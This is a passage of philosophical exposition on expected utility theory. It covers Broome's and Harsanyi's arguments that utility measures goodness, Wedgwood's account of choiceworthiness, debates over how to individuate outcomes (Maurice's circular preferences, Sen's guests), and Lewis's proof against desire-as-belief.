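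John Harsanyi, another economist, replied that the utilities express how important various goals are to a person. Broome thinks that Harsanyi was relying on the ordinary associations of the word "utility", and that he could have made a better argument. For one amount of good to be larger than another plausibly means that it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other, as we do whenever we evaluate a gamble. If 16 units for certain are exactly as good as an even chance of 64 or none, then the possible loss from 16 to 0 counts for exactly as much as the possible gain from 16 to 64. On this argument, the two steps contain equal amounts of good, so the original "units" were a bad measure, and the true amounts of good in 0, 16 and 64 units are proportional to 0, 4 and 8.

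By itself this is weak, as Broome admits, because the hope and the danger might differ in size while risk makes up the difference. But a theorem of Harsanyi's strengthens the argument. Broome states it in terms of betterness, with three premises:

- What is better for each person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- What is better overall obeys them too.
- A prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone, and two prospects that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall.

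It follows that we can represent overall betterness by adding up each person's utility. Suppose Ana and Ben count equally, and each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. This function, which made risk bad for one person, also makes inequality between people bad. If Ana has 64 units of wellbeing and Ben has none, the total utility is 8 + 0 = 8. If each has 16 units, the total is 4 + 4 = 8, so the two distributions are equally good even though the second contains half as much wellbeing.

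Utilities therefore determine how much a difference in wellbeing counts when we compare people as well as when we compare gambles. Broome thinks this makes it much more plausible that utility measures wellbeing. *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (Broome, 1992) extends the argument to different times in a person's life. If the good of a life is built up from the good at each time, the same utilities weigh one time against another.

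People who value equality can accept the theorem and reject the hypothesis. They say that Ana's 64 units really are 64 units, and that benefits matter more when they go to someone badly off. But they have to explain what makes them 64 units, if not how much they count. Other philosophers distrust the link between risk and inequality. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argue that weighing one person's gains against another's losses raises questions of fairness that don't arise when a single person takes a risk with her own prospects. Broome answers that they still need to say which of the three premises is false.

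These arguments concern what is good for people, whereas a forest may be good without being good for anyone. An independent measure of its goodness is even harder to find. We can count hectares, but the thousandth hectare may matter less than the first. The lack of a rival to utility as a measure of good simpliciter does not show that risk-neutrality about such good is correct. Without Bernoulli's hypothesis, the utility function can still rank the forest correctly among other prospects, but it cannot show how much good would be lost if the forest burned.

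### Forests and concert halls

Completeness raises a different problem. Suppose a town can afford either to protect a forest or to build a concert hall, and after careful thought neither seems better. If the two were equally good, adding one hectare to the protected forest would make it better than the hall, because the larger forest is better than the original. But one hectare seems too small to make that difference. So the original forest is apparently neither better than the hall, nor worse, nor equally good.

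Ralph Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* discusses a version of the small-improvement argument, adapted from Broome, in which someone compares a career in the church with one in the army, and then with one in the army at a salary $500 higher.

No single utility function can represent this pattern, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. A set of functions can:

| | Forest | Forest plus one hectare | Concert hall |
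|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Second function | 5 | 6 | 10 |

One option is better than another only if every function in the set gives it a higher number. Both functions put the enlarged forest above the original, so it is better. One function puts the hall above both forests and the other puts it below both, so the hall is neither better nor worse than either forest. A full set would contain infinitely many functions, but two are enough to illustrate this. Wedgwood describes a rule for choosing with such sets, on which it is rational to choose an option if at least one function ranks it top. If all three options are available, the town may choose the enlarged forest or the hall but not the original forest.

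Philosophers disagree about what the gap is. Ruth Chang thinks the forest and the hall are *on a par*, which is a fourth way for two things to compare, alongside better, worse and equally good. She denies that any of the other three relations holds, so she can treat the fact that the functions in the set rank the two differently as a sign of parity. Broome thinks "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and that the forest and the hall are a borderline case. On his view, each function is one way of making "better" precise. On each precise reading the forest is better than the hall, worse or equally good, but nothing determines which reading is correct.

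The table fits both diagnoses, but gambles may favour vagueness. If the town could also choose a park that scores 7 on both functions, neither the forest nor the hall would be better than the park, because each scores higher on one function and lower on the other. But an even chance of the forest or the hall scores 7.5 on both functions, so the gamble is better than the park. This is odd, because neither possible result is better than the park. If "better" is vague, the explanation is that on each precise reading, one result is better than the park by more than the other is worse. It is less clear what a believer in parity should say, short of giving up the rule that a gamble is better when it scores higher on every function.

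A third diagnosis is that we don't know which is better, in which case the two functions would be rival hypotheses about how good things are. Suppose they share a scale and someone gives each a credence of one half. The original forest and the hall both average 7.5, but the extra hectare raises the forest's average to 8.5, so she should favour the enlarged forest over the hall. If she still sees no reason to, her hesitation is not just uncertainty about which function is correct.

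### How beliefs about goodness could guide a choice

On the last diagnosis, expected utility theory can represent the agent after all, by using her beliefs about how good things are. Wedgwood thinks that rational choice works this way in general. He agrees with expected utility theorists that a rational choice maximises the expectation of something. Neo-Humeans think this is utility, understood as the strength of the agent's preferences. Wedgwood defends the view, which he calls neo-Aristotelian, that it is a kind of goodness.

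Wedgwood argues that nothing a neo-Humean could mean by "preference" has to obey the axioms, even in a fully rational person. One problem is that representation theorems require rankings of infinitely many prospects, and a human being can have only finitely many preferences. Decision theorists reply that it is enough if a person's preferences *could* be extended to a complete ranking without becoming incoherent. There are usually many ways to extend them, so she has a set of utility functions rather than just one. Wedgwood's case does not depend only on this problem, because he thinks preferences can also violate the axioms of coherence, such as Transitivity and Independence.

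Suppose that preferring one thing to another means liking it more. A rational person can like the prospect of reading Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* because it will be illuminating and dislike it because the book is long. She need not have a single ranking that combines the two feelings. A utility, however, has to reflect everything she thinks relevant.

Suppose instead that to prefer something is to choose it. If only the forest and the hall are available, Ines may regard both as eligible, so she prefers neither. If the enlarged forest is available too, she rules out the original forest but not the hall. She now chooses the hall over the original forest, and so prefers it, although neither has changed. Wedgwood objects that a utility function gives each option the same number whatever else is available. But a neo-Humean could define preferences by choices between two options at a time. Ines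 never chooses the hall over the original forest when they are the only options. When all three options are available, the two functions in the table and the rule for choosing still describe what she does. So this part of the argument is less decisive than Wedgwood suggests.

The remaining possibility is that preferring one thing to another consists in believing that it is better. But degrees of belief do not match degrees of preference. Someone can be certain that the forest is very slightly better than the hall, which is a strong belief but a weak preference. It is also sometimes wrong to choose what is probably better. Suppose Ines has a credence of 0.51 that the forest is better by one unit and a credence of 0.49 that the hall is better by 100 units. She thinks that the forest is probably better, but she should choose the hall, because its expected advantage is 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1 =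 48.49 units.

We can avoid these problems by saying that she prefers whichever option has the greater expected goodness. To find the expected goodness of an option *A*, we take all the hypotheses *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ about how good it might be, multiply its goodness on each hypothesis by her credence in that hypothesis, and add up the results:

EG(*A*) = P(*S*₁)*G*(*A*, *S*₁) + … + P(*S*ₙ)*G*(*A*, *S*ₙ).

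Preferences of this kind automatically obey the axioms of coherence if Ines's credences obey the laws of probability. For example, if A has higher average goodness than B, and B has higher average goodness than C, then A has higher average goodness than C. But Wedgwood concludes that "preference" and "utility" are then redundant. Ines's credences about goodness guide her choice, and her preferences only follow from them.

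On this account, an argument about what is good can change how Ines ranks the forest. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 that great age gives trees merit, in which case the forest's survival is worth 110 units, and of 0.1 that it doesn't, in which case it is worth 10. Its expected goodness is 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 10 = 100. If an argument convinces her that age gives trees no merit, the expected goodness falls to 10. The pill that ends her care for the forest would lower her utility without changing these credences. Her later choices would then conflict with her own beliefs about what is good. Wedgwood's account also separates Ines from Tomás, who has the same utilities but doesn't think that the forest merits anything. The difference between them lies in their credences. (Desire-as-expectation is a related thesis about desire, that a rational agent desires a thing exactly as much as she expects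 it to be good.)

A neo-Humean can reply that Tomás is a counterexample, because his preferences obey all the axioms without being beliefs about goodness. Wedgwood can accept that such a person could exist. He claims that mere likings and choices are not required to be coherent, so Tomás would not be irrational if his preferences violated the axioms. The neo-Humean must then explain why someone who sees nothing in favour of what he wants is rationally required to have coherent preferences.

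Wedgwood's own view has a difficulty with risk. It seems rational to choose 100 units of good for certain over an even chance of 201 or none, although the gamble has an expected value of 100.5. So rational choice does not maximise the expectation of good in any familiar sense. Wedgwood responds that the relevant goodness must be a special kind, which he calls choiceworthiness. Bernoulli's hypothesis is true of choiceworthiness by design, since a rational choice maximises expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness also depends on what else is available. The hall is more choiceworthy than the original forest if and only if the enlarged forest is also an option.

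Wedgwood acknowledges that this is only the beginning of an account. As the account stands, a neo-Humean could reply that choiceworthiness is redundant too. If we can find out how choiceworthy an option is only by asking what it would be rational to choose, choiceworthiness explains rational choice no better than utility did. Wedgwood also needs a way to assign numbers to choiceworthiness. He argues that neo-Humeans can't treat an option as a different prospect whenever the alternatives change, because the representation theorem needs the same outcomes to appear in many different lotteries. Since choiceworthiness changes with the alternatives, he can't use the theorem to measure choiceworthiness either.

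### Goodness and idealised desires

Broome and Wedgwood both need facts about what is better than what. On a realist view of these facts, the forest's survival is good whatever anyone wants or would want. Idealising subjectivism, a popular alternative, holds that something is good relative to Ines if and only if, *and because*, she would want it after some process of idealisation. The process might include learning all the relevant facts, imagining them vividly and removing inconsistencies from her attitudes.

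Without the words "and because", a realist could accept the definition. She could say that a fully informed Ines would notice that the forest is good and therefore want it to survive. The subjectivist holds instead that the forest is good because the idealised Ines would want it to survive. The preference-satisfaction theory that Broome rejects needs the same words, since it holds that a person's preferring a thing *makes* it better for her.

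A realist and a subjectivist could therefore agree about every utility and still disagree about what grounds Ines's concern. But on the subjectivist view, the theory still depends on preference. What is better relative to Ines is just what her idealised self would prefer, so the case for the axioms must again appeal to rational preference.

The direction of explanation also affects which idealisation we should choose. We check that kitchen scales are working because flour has a weight of its own, which broken scales would measure wrongly. If the reading *made* the flour weigh what it does, we would have no such reason to check. Similarly, a realist can prefer the judgment of a well-informed Ines to that of a hypnotised Ines because it is more likely to be right about the forest. A subjectivist cannot say this, because until he has chosen an idealisation there is nothing for her judgment to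 be right about. He can appeal to the ways of making up her mind that Ines now trusts, but she may never have considered which ones to trust, or her views about them may conflict.

Different idealisations might also produce different rankings. Suppose Ines would end up ranking the forest above the hall if she spent a year with ecologists and then a year with musicians, but the hall above the forest if she spent those years in the reverse order. If both orders are equally ideal, the subjectivist should say that the forest is neither better nor worse than the hall relative to Ines. The two functions in the table could then belong to two possible versions of her. A realist can say that one of the orders led her to the wrong ranking.

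Different people may also want different things after idealisation. If the man who wants someone to count blades of grass would still want this after any amount of information and reflection, then the counting is good relative to him, and a subjectivist cannot call him mistaken. Likewise, if Tomás would still want to save the forest after idealisation, the forest's survival is good relative to him, even though he regards the wish as a quirk. The subjectivist could avoid this result by counting only wants that an idealised Tomás would endorse. But endorsing a want looks very much like thinking that its object is good, which is what the account is meant to explain.

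## Which differences between outcomes may count

Utilities attach to outcomes, whether they measure preference or goodness. We have to describe each outcome as fully as the decision requires, but it is not obvious how much detail that is. Suppose Ines could save the forest either by buying the land or by forging a deed. We could describe these as two routes to one outcome or as two different outcomes, and whether her preferences obey the axioms may depend on which description we use. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that we can't choose between these descriptions without judging which differences are worth caring about. If he is right, expected utility theory depends on judgments about value before we assign any utilities.

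### Maurice's circle

Broome's opponents are Humeans, by which he means people who believe that no preference is irrational on its own. A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, adds that some preferences are irrational in combination, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It is also irrational, on the moderate view, to prefer the result of one act to the result of another and yet prefer the second act, unless you care about the acts themselves. Moderate Humeanism is the natural position for someone who thinks the axioms are all there is to practical rationality, because the axioms restrict how preferences fit together without ruling out any single one.

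Given a choice between Rome and mountaineering, Maurice prefers Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. Given a choice between staying at home and Rome, he prefers staying at home, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he prefers mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences are circular, which violates Transitivity. No utility function fits them, because it would have to assign home a higher number than Rome, Rome a higher number than mountaineering, and mountaineering a higher number than home.

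Maurice has an answer to this. Staying at home is cowardly only when he has refused the mountains, so he regards "home, having refused Rome" and "home, having refused the mountains" as different outcomes. With four outcomes instead of three, the circle vanishes:

| Outcome | Utility for Maurice |
|---|---|
| Home, having refused Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, having refused the mountains | 0 |

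In each of his three choices, Maurice now takes the option with the higher number.

But anyone can give this answer. Suppose Bea makes the same three choices because she keeps losing track of what she wants, without thinking about courage at all. We can divide up her outcomes in the same way. If we describe every option together with the one refused, the three choices involve six outcomes, and each outcome appears in only one choice. Transitivity restricts a set of comparisons only when they have outcomes in common, so no pattern of choices between two options could violate it. Even someone who pays for a series of swaps and ends up with the ticket to Rome that she started with could say that she now has something new, which is Rome having refused the mountains.

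So the moderate Humean faces a dilemma. If outcomes are coarse, like "home" and "Rome", Maurice breaks the axioms merely by caring about courage, and so will people who care about loyalty or good manners. If outcomes can be as fine as anyone likes, nobody's choices break the axioms, and the moderate Humean's view collapses into the extreme Humean's.

### Preferences that no choice could reveal

A Humean might point out that Transitivity still constrains Maurice's preferences among the finer outcomes. According to the table, he would rather stay at home after refusing Rome than go mountaineering, by 3 to 1. If he denies having this preference, his preferences are inconsistent after all.

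But Maurice could never face that choice. If mountaineering is available and he stays at home, he has refused the mountains, so he gets the outcome worth 0 and not the one worth 3. We could instead let him choose between receiving an invitation to Rome, which he would decline, and one to the mountains, which he would accept. But if he picks the invitation to Rome, he has avoided the mountains, and this may seem cowardly to him too. If so, offering him this choice also changes the outcome we wanted him to rank.

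Broome calls a preference practical if the person could face a choice between the two things it compares. For any circle of practical preferences, we can invent non-practical preferences that make the whole collection consistent. A Humean cannot object to any of the invented preferences, because she thinks no preference is irrational on its own. She therefore must accept that rationality allows every pattern of practical preferences, which are the ones people act on.

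It is also hard to say what a non-practical preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, as Broome assumes in *Ethics out of Economics*, then Maurice has no preference between mountaineering and staying at home after refusing Rome, because there is no such choice. The preference might instead be a feeling he has when he imagines the two outcomes, or a judgment that one of them is better. The Humean will want to avoid treating it as a judgment, because that makes Maurice's preferences depend on his beliefs about what is good.

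### Differences that justify a preference

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) sets out Broome's two suggestions for avoiding emptiness. The principle of individuation treats two outcomes as different if and only if some difference between them would make it rational to prefer one to the other. The requirement of indifference lets us divide outcomes as finely as we like, but requires people to be indifferent between two outcomes when no difference between them justifies a preference.

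Suppose Bea stays at home after refusing a trip, and which trip she refused makes no difference to her that could justify a preference. Under the principle of individuation, staying at home is then a single outcome, so her preferences are circular. Under the requirement of indifference, there are two such outcomes, but she must rank them equally, so her preferences are again circular. Maurice is rational if having refused the mountains can justify a preference against staying at home. If he is foolish to think that avoiding a dangerous hobby is at all shameful, his preferences are as irrational as Bea's. Broome leaves this open. His argument relies on the claim that a Humean can't adopt either rule, because each implies that some preferences are irrational whatever else the person prefers.

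The rules give goodness a limited role in the theory. Judgments about what merits concern affect the list of outcomes, but not the utilities that an agent assigns to them. The rules determine whether a preference between two outcomes could be rational, which need not settle what the preference should be. If the survival and the loss of the forest are different outcomes, the rules alone let Ines assign them any utilities she likes. They also don't distinguish her from Tomás, who has the same utilities but sees no merit in the forest, since both of them face the same outcomes.

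We also need to know whether a difference must really justify a preference or whether it is enough that the agent believes it does. Suppose that Maurice has thought hard about courage but is wrong about it. If only real justification counts, he is irrational because of an error about value that he can't detect. According to a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Bermúdez raises a related objection to interpreting the theory as about which outcomes are better rather than which ones people prefer. He argues that the theory could not then guide action, because people can't use the betterness relation itself in their reasoning. Maurice can use his *beliefs* about what is cowardly, so it seems better to let these decide. But then a description of Maurice has to include his beliefs about what justifies his preferences as well as about what will happen.

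### Letting the agent's concerns decide

Humeans would prefer to say that Maurice's outcomes depend on what he cares about, whether or not it merits his care. In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996) asks what "utility" could mean if decision theory is to be a theory of practical rationality. Mamou reports that Dreier thinks Broome's rules restrict preferences too much. Dreier would ask whether Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home *because* he cares about what he would be refusing. If so, Maurice has two outcomes called "home", and his preferences are rational. If he hasn't noticed that his preferences form a circle, or has noticed but doesn't care about the difference between the two outcomes, they are irrational.

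In his lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz similarly defines outcomes so that they settle everything the agent ultimately cares about. In one example, Emily is undecided between a red mug and a blue one, and somewhat arbitrarily buys the red. Soon afterwards someone offers her £1 to swap it for the blue mug, and she declines. Her refusal would make no sense if her utilities depended only on which mug and how much money she had. If she had thought the red mug better, she would not have been undecided, and if she had thought the mugs equally good, she would have taken the pound. But she may dislike giving up things she owns. Then "has the blue mug" and "has the blue mug, having given up the red one" are different outcomes for her, and she can assign a lower utility to the second.

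This approach lets the axioms rule out some preferences without any claim about what is good. Bea doesn't care which trip she refused, so "home" counts as a single outcome for her, and her preferences are inconsistent by her own standards.

It is harder to turn the idea into a test. Dreier's test, in Mamou's account, is whether Maurice would prefer staying at home after refusing Rome to going mountaineering, if he imagined having that choice. Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for other reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because being in Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her ranking is therefore

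Rome, having refused the mountains > mountaineering > home > Rome, having refused home.

This is consistent, but Mauricette fails the test because she prefers mountaineering to staying at home whatever else she has refused. We could repair the test by asking about every pair of outcomes, including the two Romes. Mamou thinks this would be too demanding, since people would have to examine a great many impossible choices before they could call themselves rational. That is a problem if a person must pass the test to *be* rational, but less of one if the test is only a way for other people to find out what she cares about. Mauricette cares about what she gives up when she goes to Rome, so she satisfies the idea behind the test even though she fails the test itself.

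Mamou defends moderate Humeanism in another way. Anyone who applies decision theory assumes that the description of the problem contains everything the agent cares about. Maurice can assume this of the list of three outcomes or the list of four, but not both. His preferences are irrational if the list of three is complete, but not if the list of four is. Mamou thinks that decision theory does not determine which list is right, and that a separate theory of representation should. So Broome's argument does not show that the axioms need help from judgments about value. Mamou admits, however, that an anti-Humean might still win the argument about the separate theory.

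He illustrates the division of labour with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. When the options are to save 200 people for certain or to take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, most people choose the certain option. When the options are that 400 people die for certain or that there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, most people choose the gamble. The numbers of deaths and the probabilities are the same in both versions, so psychologists usually call this pattern inconsistent. But that assumes people don't care about the difference between being saved and not dying. Most of them probably don't, and would be embarrassed to see the two versions side by side. On Dreier's view, they are irrational for the same reason as Bea, but someone who sincerely cared about the wording would be consistent. Broome could still call her irrational,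 because the wording gives nobody a reason to choose differently.

Jeffrey's version of decision theory doesn't need to give "I stay at home" a fixed place in Maurice's ranking. It assigns any proposition a number called desirability, which measures how much the agent would welcome its being true. The desirability of "I stay at home" is an average of the desirabilities of staying in a cowardly way and staying in some other way, weighted by how likely Maurice thinks each is if he stays. If these are worth 0 and 3, and he thinks there is a 0.4 chance that staying would be cowardly, the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Once he knows that he is choosing between home and Rome, he is sure that staying wouldn't be cowardly, and the figure rises to 3. If he is choosing between home and the mountains, it falls to 0. His preferences change because his information does, so he never has circular preferences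 at one time. But Mamou points out that we still have to decide which features of staying at home to include. We could do the same for Bea by replacing cowardice with any other feature that is present in one choice and absent in the other.

Dreier's approach saves moderate Humeanism from emptiness, provided that there are facts about what people care about beyond their practical preferences. A Humean can find evidence of such facts if, for example, Maurice blushes when a friend mentions the Alps, or remembers one quiet week at home with pleasure and another with shame. Still, Mamou suspects that decision theory can't explain caring in terms of belief and desire, and would have to add it as a new attitude. The Humean therefore needs a richer account of the mind than a ranking of available options, but that account need not include beliefs about what is good.

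She also has to accept whatever concerns people turn out to have. Imagine a man whose choices form the same cycle as Maurice's because he hates to stay at home after refusing a trip whose name begins with M. If he really cares about this, his outcomes are as legitimate as Maurice's on Dreier's view. On Broome's rules, he is irrational unless the letter makes a difference that could justify a preference. Humeans will see him as harmlessly odd, like the man who wants someone to count blades of grass. Broome's argument gives them no independent reason to change their minds, because they already deny that a basic concern can be misplaced.

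### Guests, processes and duties

The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who would like an apple but won't take the last one, so he takes an apple if there are two in the bowl and nothing if there is only one. A utility function for "apple" and "nothing" can't represent this, because each would need a higher number than the other. If we count manners as part of the outcomes, we can assign 5 to eating an apple and leaving one, 3 to eating nothing, and 1 to eating the last apple. Mamou retells another of Sen's examples, in which a guest's choices form a circle like Maurice's. The guest prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but out of politeness takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as what the person is trying to do.

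How we describe the guest's outcomes also affects what we predict he will do in other situations. He may mind depriving others of the last apple, or he may mind being seen to take it. Both descriptions fit his behaviour at the table. If everyone else goes out of the room, he will still leave the apple if he minds depriving others, but he will eat it if he only minds being seen. We can therefore learn more about what someone is concerned about by describing outcomes more finely, but we can't learn whether he thinks good manners merit that concern or simply still has it from his upbringing.

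Martin Sandbu has discussed people with preferences about processes, who care how a result comes about as well as what it is. Ines might prefer that the forest be saved by a vote of the local residents than by a bribe to a minister, even if the same trees survive. We can give her a utility of 100 for the first outcome and 60 for the second. We can treat the coin toss for medicine the same way if we count "Ana gets the medicine after a fair toss" as a separate outcome.

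Processes are harder to fit into von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem than manners are. The theorem covers a lottery that gives "Ana gets the medicine after a fair toss" a probability of 1. But if Ana was certain to get the medicine, the toss was not fair. To obey the axioms, a person who cares about fairness must still rank this impossible lottery, and no choice could reveal that preference either. Jeffrey's version of expected utility theory avoids this particular difficulty because it leaves out impossible lotteries.

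The description of an outcome can also include whether the agent broke a duty. Suppose Ines thinks she should not lie, even to stop other people from lying. If she ranked every lie as equally bad, she would tell one lie to prevent two. We can avoid this by assigning a utility of −10 to a lie she tells now and −1 to each lie someone else tells. Lying then has a utility of −10 and letting two other people lie has a utility of −2, so she tells the truth. Moral philosophers call this kind of redescription consequentialising, because it presents a duty as a concern about consequences.

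The words "I" and "now" both matter here. Suppose Ines can prevent herself from telling two lies tomorrow by telling one today. If each of her lies has a utility of −10, she will lie today, because −10 is better than −20. If she thinks lying is wrong even for this purpose, we have to change the utility of each of tomorrow's lies, perhaps to −1, and change it back when tomorrow comes. Her utility function will then change from day to day even though her opinion of lying never does. Similarly, if Tomás accepts the same duty, his function assigns −10 to each of his own lies and −1 to each of hers, while her function does the reverse. So these utilities can't measure how bad each lie is simpliciter, since a lie by Ines would have to be both ten times as bad as a lie by Tomás and a tenth as bad.

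The redescription shows that a utility function can represent Ines's choices. This answers critics who say that anyone who maximises utility must be willing to break a promise or tell a lie whenever doing so would prevent more broken promises or lies. We can also check the numbers against her choices. Ines should be willing to lie to prevent eleven lies by other people, since −10 is better than −11. And if a job is certain to prevent two lies but carries a 0.15 chance that she will have to lie on the spot, she should take it, because the expected loss of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 is less than 2. If she refuses, −10 is the wrong number. If she would refuse however small the chance and however many lies she could prevent, no finite number is right, and her preferences violate Continuity.

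But the 10 doesn't explain why Ines refuses to lie. We chose it because she won't lie even to prevent two lies, and any number above 2 would have given the same result. Her reason might be that the person in front of her trusts her and that lying would betray that trust. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks that we value persons and things and not states of the world, would add that Ines is concerned for this person and not for the absence of a lie. A man who refuses to lie because lying makes him stammer could have the same 10.

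The 10 doesn't justify her refusal either. Someone who thinks Ines is too scrupulous, and should tell one lie to prevent two, could give every lie a weight of 1, and his preferences might satisfy the axioms just as well as hers. Showing him her numbers could not persuade him, so she would have to argue that people are answerable for their own lies in a way they aren't for other people's. If she succeeded, he would have a reason to change his numbers.

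## Lewis's proof against equating desire with belief about the good

An argument about lying can change someone's utilities only if beliefs about what is good can affect desires. Anti-Humeans hold that believing something good can by itself rationally require wanting it, and Humeans deny this. The simplest anti-Humean proposal is desire-as-belief, the thesis that a rational agent desires a thing exactly to the degree that she believes it good. This would explain how an argument about the merit of old trees can lower Ines's utility for the forest. It would also imply that Tomás is irrational, since he wants the forest to survive but sees nothing good in it.

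The philosopher David Lewis tried to show that decision theory rules this thesis out. He published one proof in 1988 and a simpler one in 1996, and a 1999 collection of his papers contains both.

### Meane and Neiss

The first paper, *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999), begins with a department choosing between two candidates for a job. Neiss is your old friend, and is affable, sensible and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but is slightly better at philosophy. You would love to have Neiss as a colleague and want nothing to do with Meane. But you believe that, all things considered, it would be good for Meane to get the job, so you reluctantly vote for Meane. The anti-Humean says that your belief about what is good has moved you to act against your desire.

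Lewis replies that you had a desire on each side. Your desire for Neiss's company is warm, since you feel enthusiasm and enjoy the prospect of working together. Your desire to hire the best candidate is cold, but cold desires can move people too. In the second paper, *Desire as belief II* (Lewis 1999), he notes that Hume called some passions "calm". He restates Hume's view as the claim that our actions serve our values according to our credences. He counts any state that moves us as a desire, and admits that this may make the Humean view trivially true.

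An anti-Humean can accept the cold desire and ask where it came from. Lewis has her say that nobody can believe that something would be good without desiring it. In *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, Adrian Piper objects that Lewis names nobody who holds this view, and that the view is implausible. She points out that someone can sincerely believe that a fair redistribution of wealth would be good and still want to keep her own unfair share. But Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, read desire-as-belief as a claim about rational agents only, since everyday experience would refute it as a claim about everyone. On their reading, Piper's example is a problem only if the person who wants to keep her share is fully rational.

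### Desirability and learning

Lewis's proof uses Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which each proposition *A* has a desirability V(*A*). Suppose that exactly one of the possibilities *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ is true. Then

V(*A*) = V(*A* & *S*₁)C(*S*₁ | *A*) + … + V(*A* & *S*ₙ)C(*S*ₙ | *A*).

C measures the agent's credences, and C(*S* | *A*) is her credence in *S* supposing *A* is true, which equals C(*A* & *S*) divided by C(*A*).

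Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, give an example with two boxes, one of which is yours. The red box contains $100 if a coin landed heads and nothing if tails. The blue box contains $80. If we measure value in dollars, the desirability of owning the red box is 100 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 50, so you should hope that yours is the blue one. You should hope this even if the coin landed heads, because desirability depends on what you believe now.

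Lewis did not accept Jeffrey's theory as a guide to choice, but he thought it measured desirability well enough. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that winning a million dollars is highly desirable even if you can do nothing to bring it about.

The proof also needs a rule for learning. If you learn *E* and nothing else, your new credence in any proposition *X* should be your old credence in *X* on the supposition that *E* is true:

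C_new(*X*) = C(*X* | *E*).

Now let *Å*, pronounced "A-halo", be the proposition that *A* is good. Desire-as-belief is the equation

V(*A*) = C(*Å*).

Credences lie between 0 and 1, so desirabilities must too. The scale of desirability is partly a matter of choice, so we can rescale them to fit this range if there are limits to how much the agent wants anything. The equation must hold for every proposition *A* and every set of credences a rational agent might have. *Å* must also be the same proposition whoever is thinking about it and whatever else she believes.

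Even apart from Lewis's proof, Russell and Hawthorne find it odd to equate desire with belief about the good, because this confuses how likely a thing is to be good with how good it might be. If a box certainly contains a pair of socks, you can be sure that getting it would be good, but you needn't want it much. If a second box probably contains socks but might contain a deadly python, getting it would probably be good, but you should hope not to get it. We can avoid this problem for now by supposing that everything is either good (1) or not (0).

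### The 1996 proof

Let *A* be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and suppose your credences and desires satisfy the equation. The simpler proof is about what happens when you learn *A*.

1. Before you learn anything, V(*A*) = C(*Å*).
2. The equation must still hold after you learn *A*. So the desirability of *A* must then equal your new credence in *Å*, which is C(*Å* | *A*).
3. Learning *A* does not change the desirability of *A*.
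4. So C(*Å* | *A*) = C(*Å*), which means that *A* and *Å* are probabilistically independent.

The third step follows from Jeffrey's formula, as Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, explains. The credences that the formula uses to weight the possibilities already suppose that *A* is true, so learning that *A* is true leaves them as they were. The values of completely specific possibilities must also stay the same. In defence of this, Lewis says that such a possibility already includes the facts about what is good, so we need not consult our own opinions about goodness to assign it a value. (Some critics reject the third step, because they think that the desirability of a proposition does change when one comes to believe it.)

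Independence is hard to accept even without the rest of the proof. If you know that the appointments committee has good judgment, the news that it has appointed Meane is evidence that the appointment is good, so C(*Å* | *A*) should be higher than C(*Å*). Desire-as-belief implies that you should not treat the committee's decision as evidence in this way.

The proof does not rely on our finding this implausible, because ordinary learning can destroy independence even where it holds at first. Suppose that C(*A*) = 0.5 and C(*Å*) = 0.4, and the two are independent. Your credence that both are true is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and we can find the other three combinations in the same way. The table gives these credences and shows how two pieces of evidence would change them, rounded to two decimal places.

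| | At the start | After learning "*A* or *Å*" | After learning "*A* or not *Å*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that is good | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Meane gets the job, and that is not good | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Meane does not get it, but it would be good | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Meane does not get it, and it would not be good | 0.3 | 0 | 0.38 |
| C(*Å*) | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| C(*Å* given *A*) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

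Suppose someone who knows the result of the vote, and whose judgment you trust completely, tells you only that either Meane has got the job or it would be good if Meane did. This rules out the last of the four combinations. Your credences in the other three must now add up to 1, so we divide each by 0.7. Your credence in *Å* rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. But your credence in *Å* given *A* is still 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, because the evidence rules out none of the cases in which Meane gets the job. *A* and *Å* are no longer independent, so the equation cannot hold both now and after you learn *A*.

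Russell and Hawthorne's version of the argument makes the conflict more direct. If *A* is true, then "*A* or *Å*" is true, so supposing *A* already takes that information into account. Learning it therefore can't change the desirability of *A*, which remains 0.4 while your belief that *A* is good rises to 0.57. You can prevent the rise only by having no credence in the last combination from the start. But then you would have to be certain that if Meane's appointment is not good, it will happen. In general, whatever is not good would have to be the case, which Russell and Hawthorne call the Pessimistic Conclusion.

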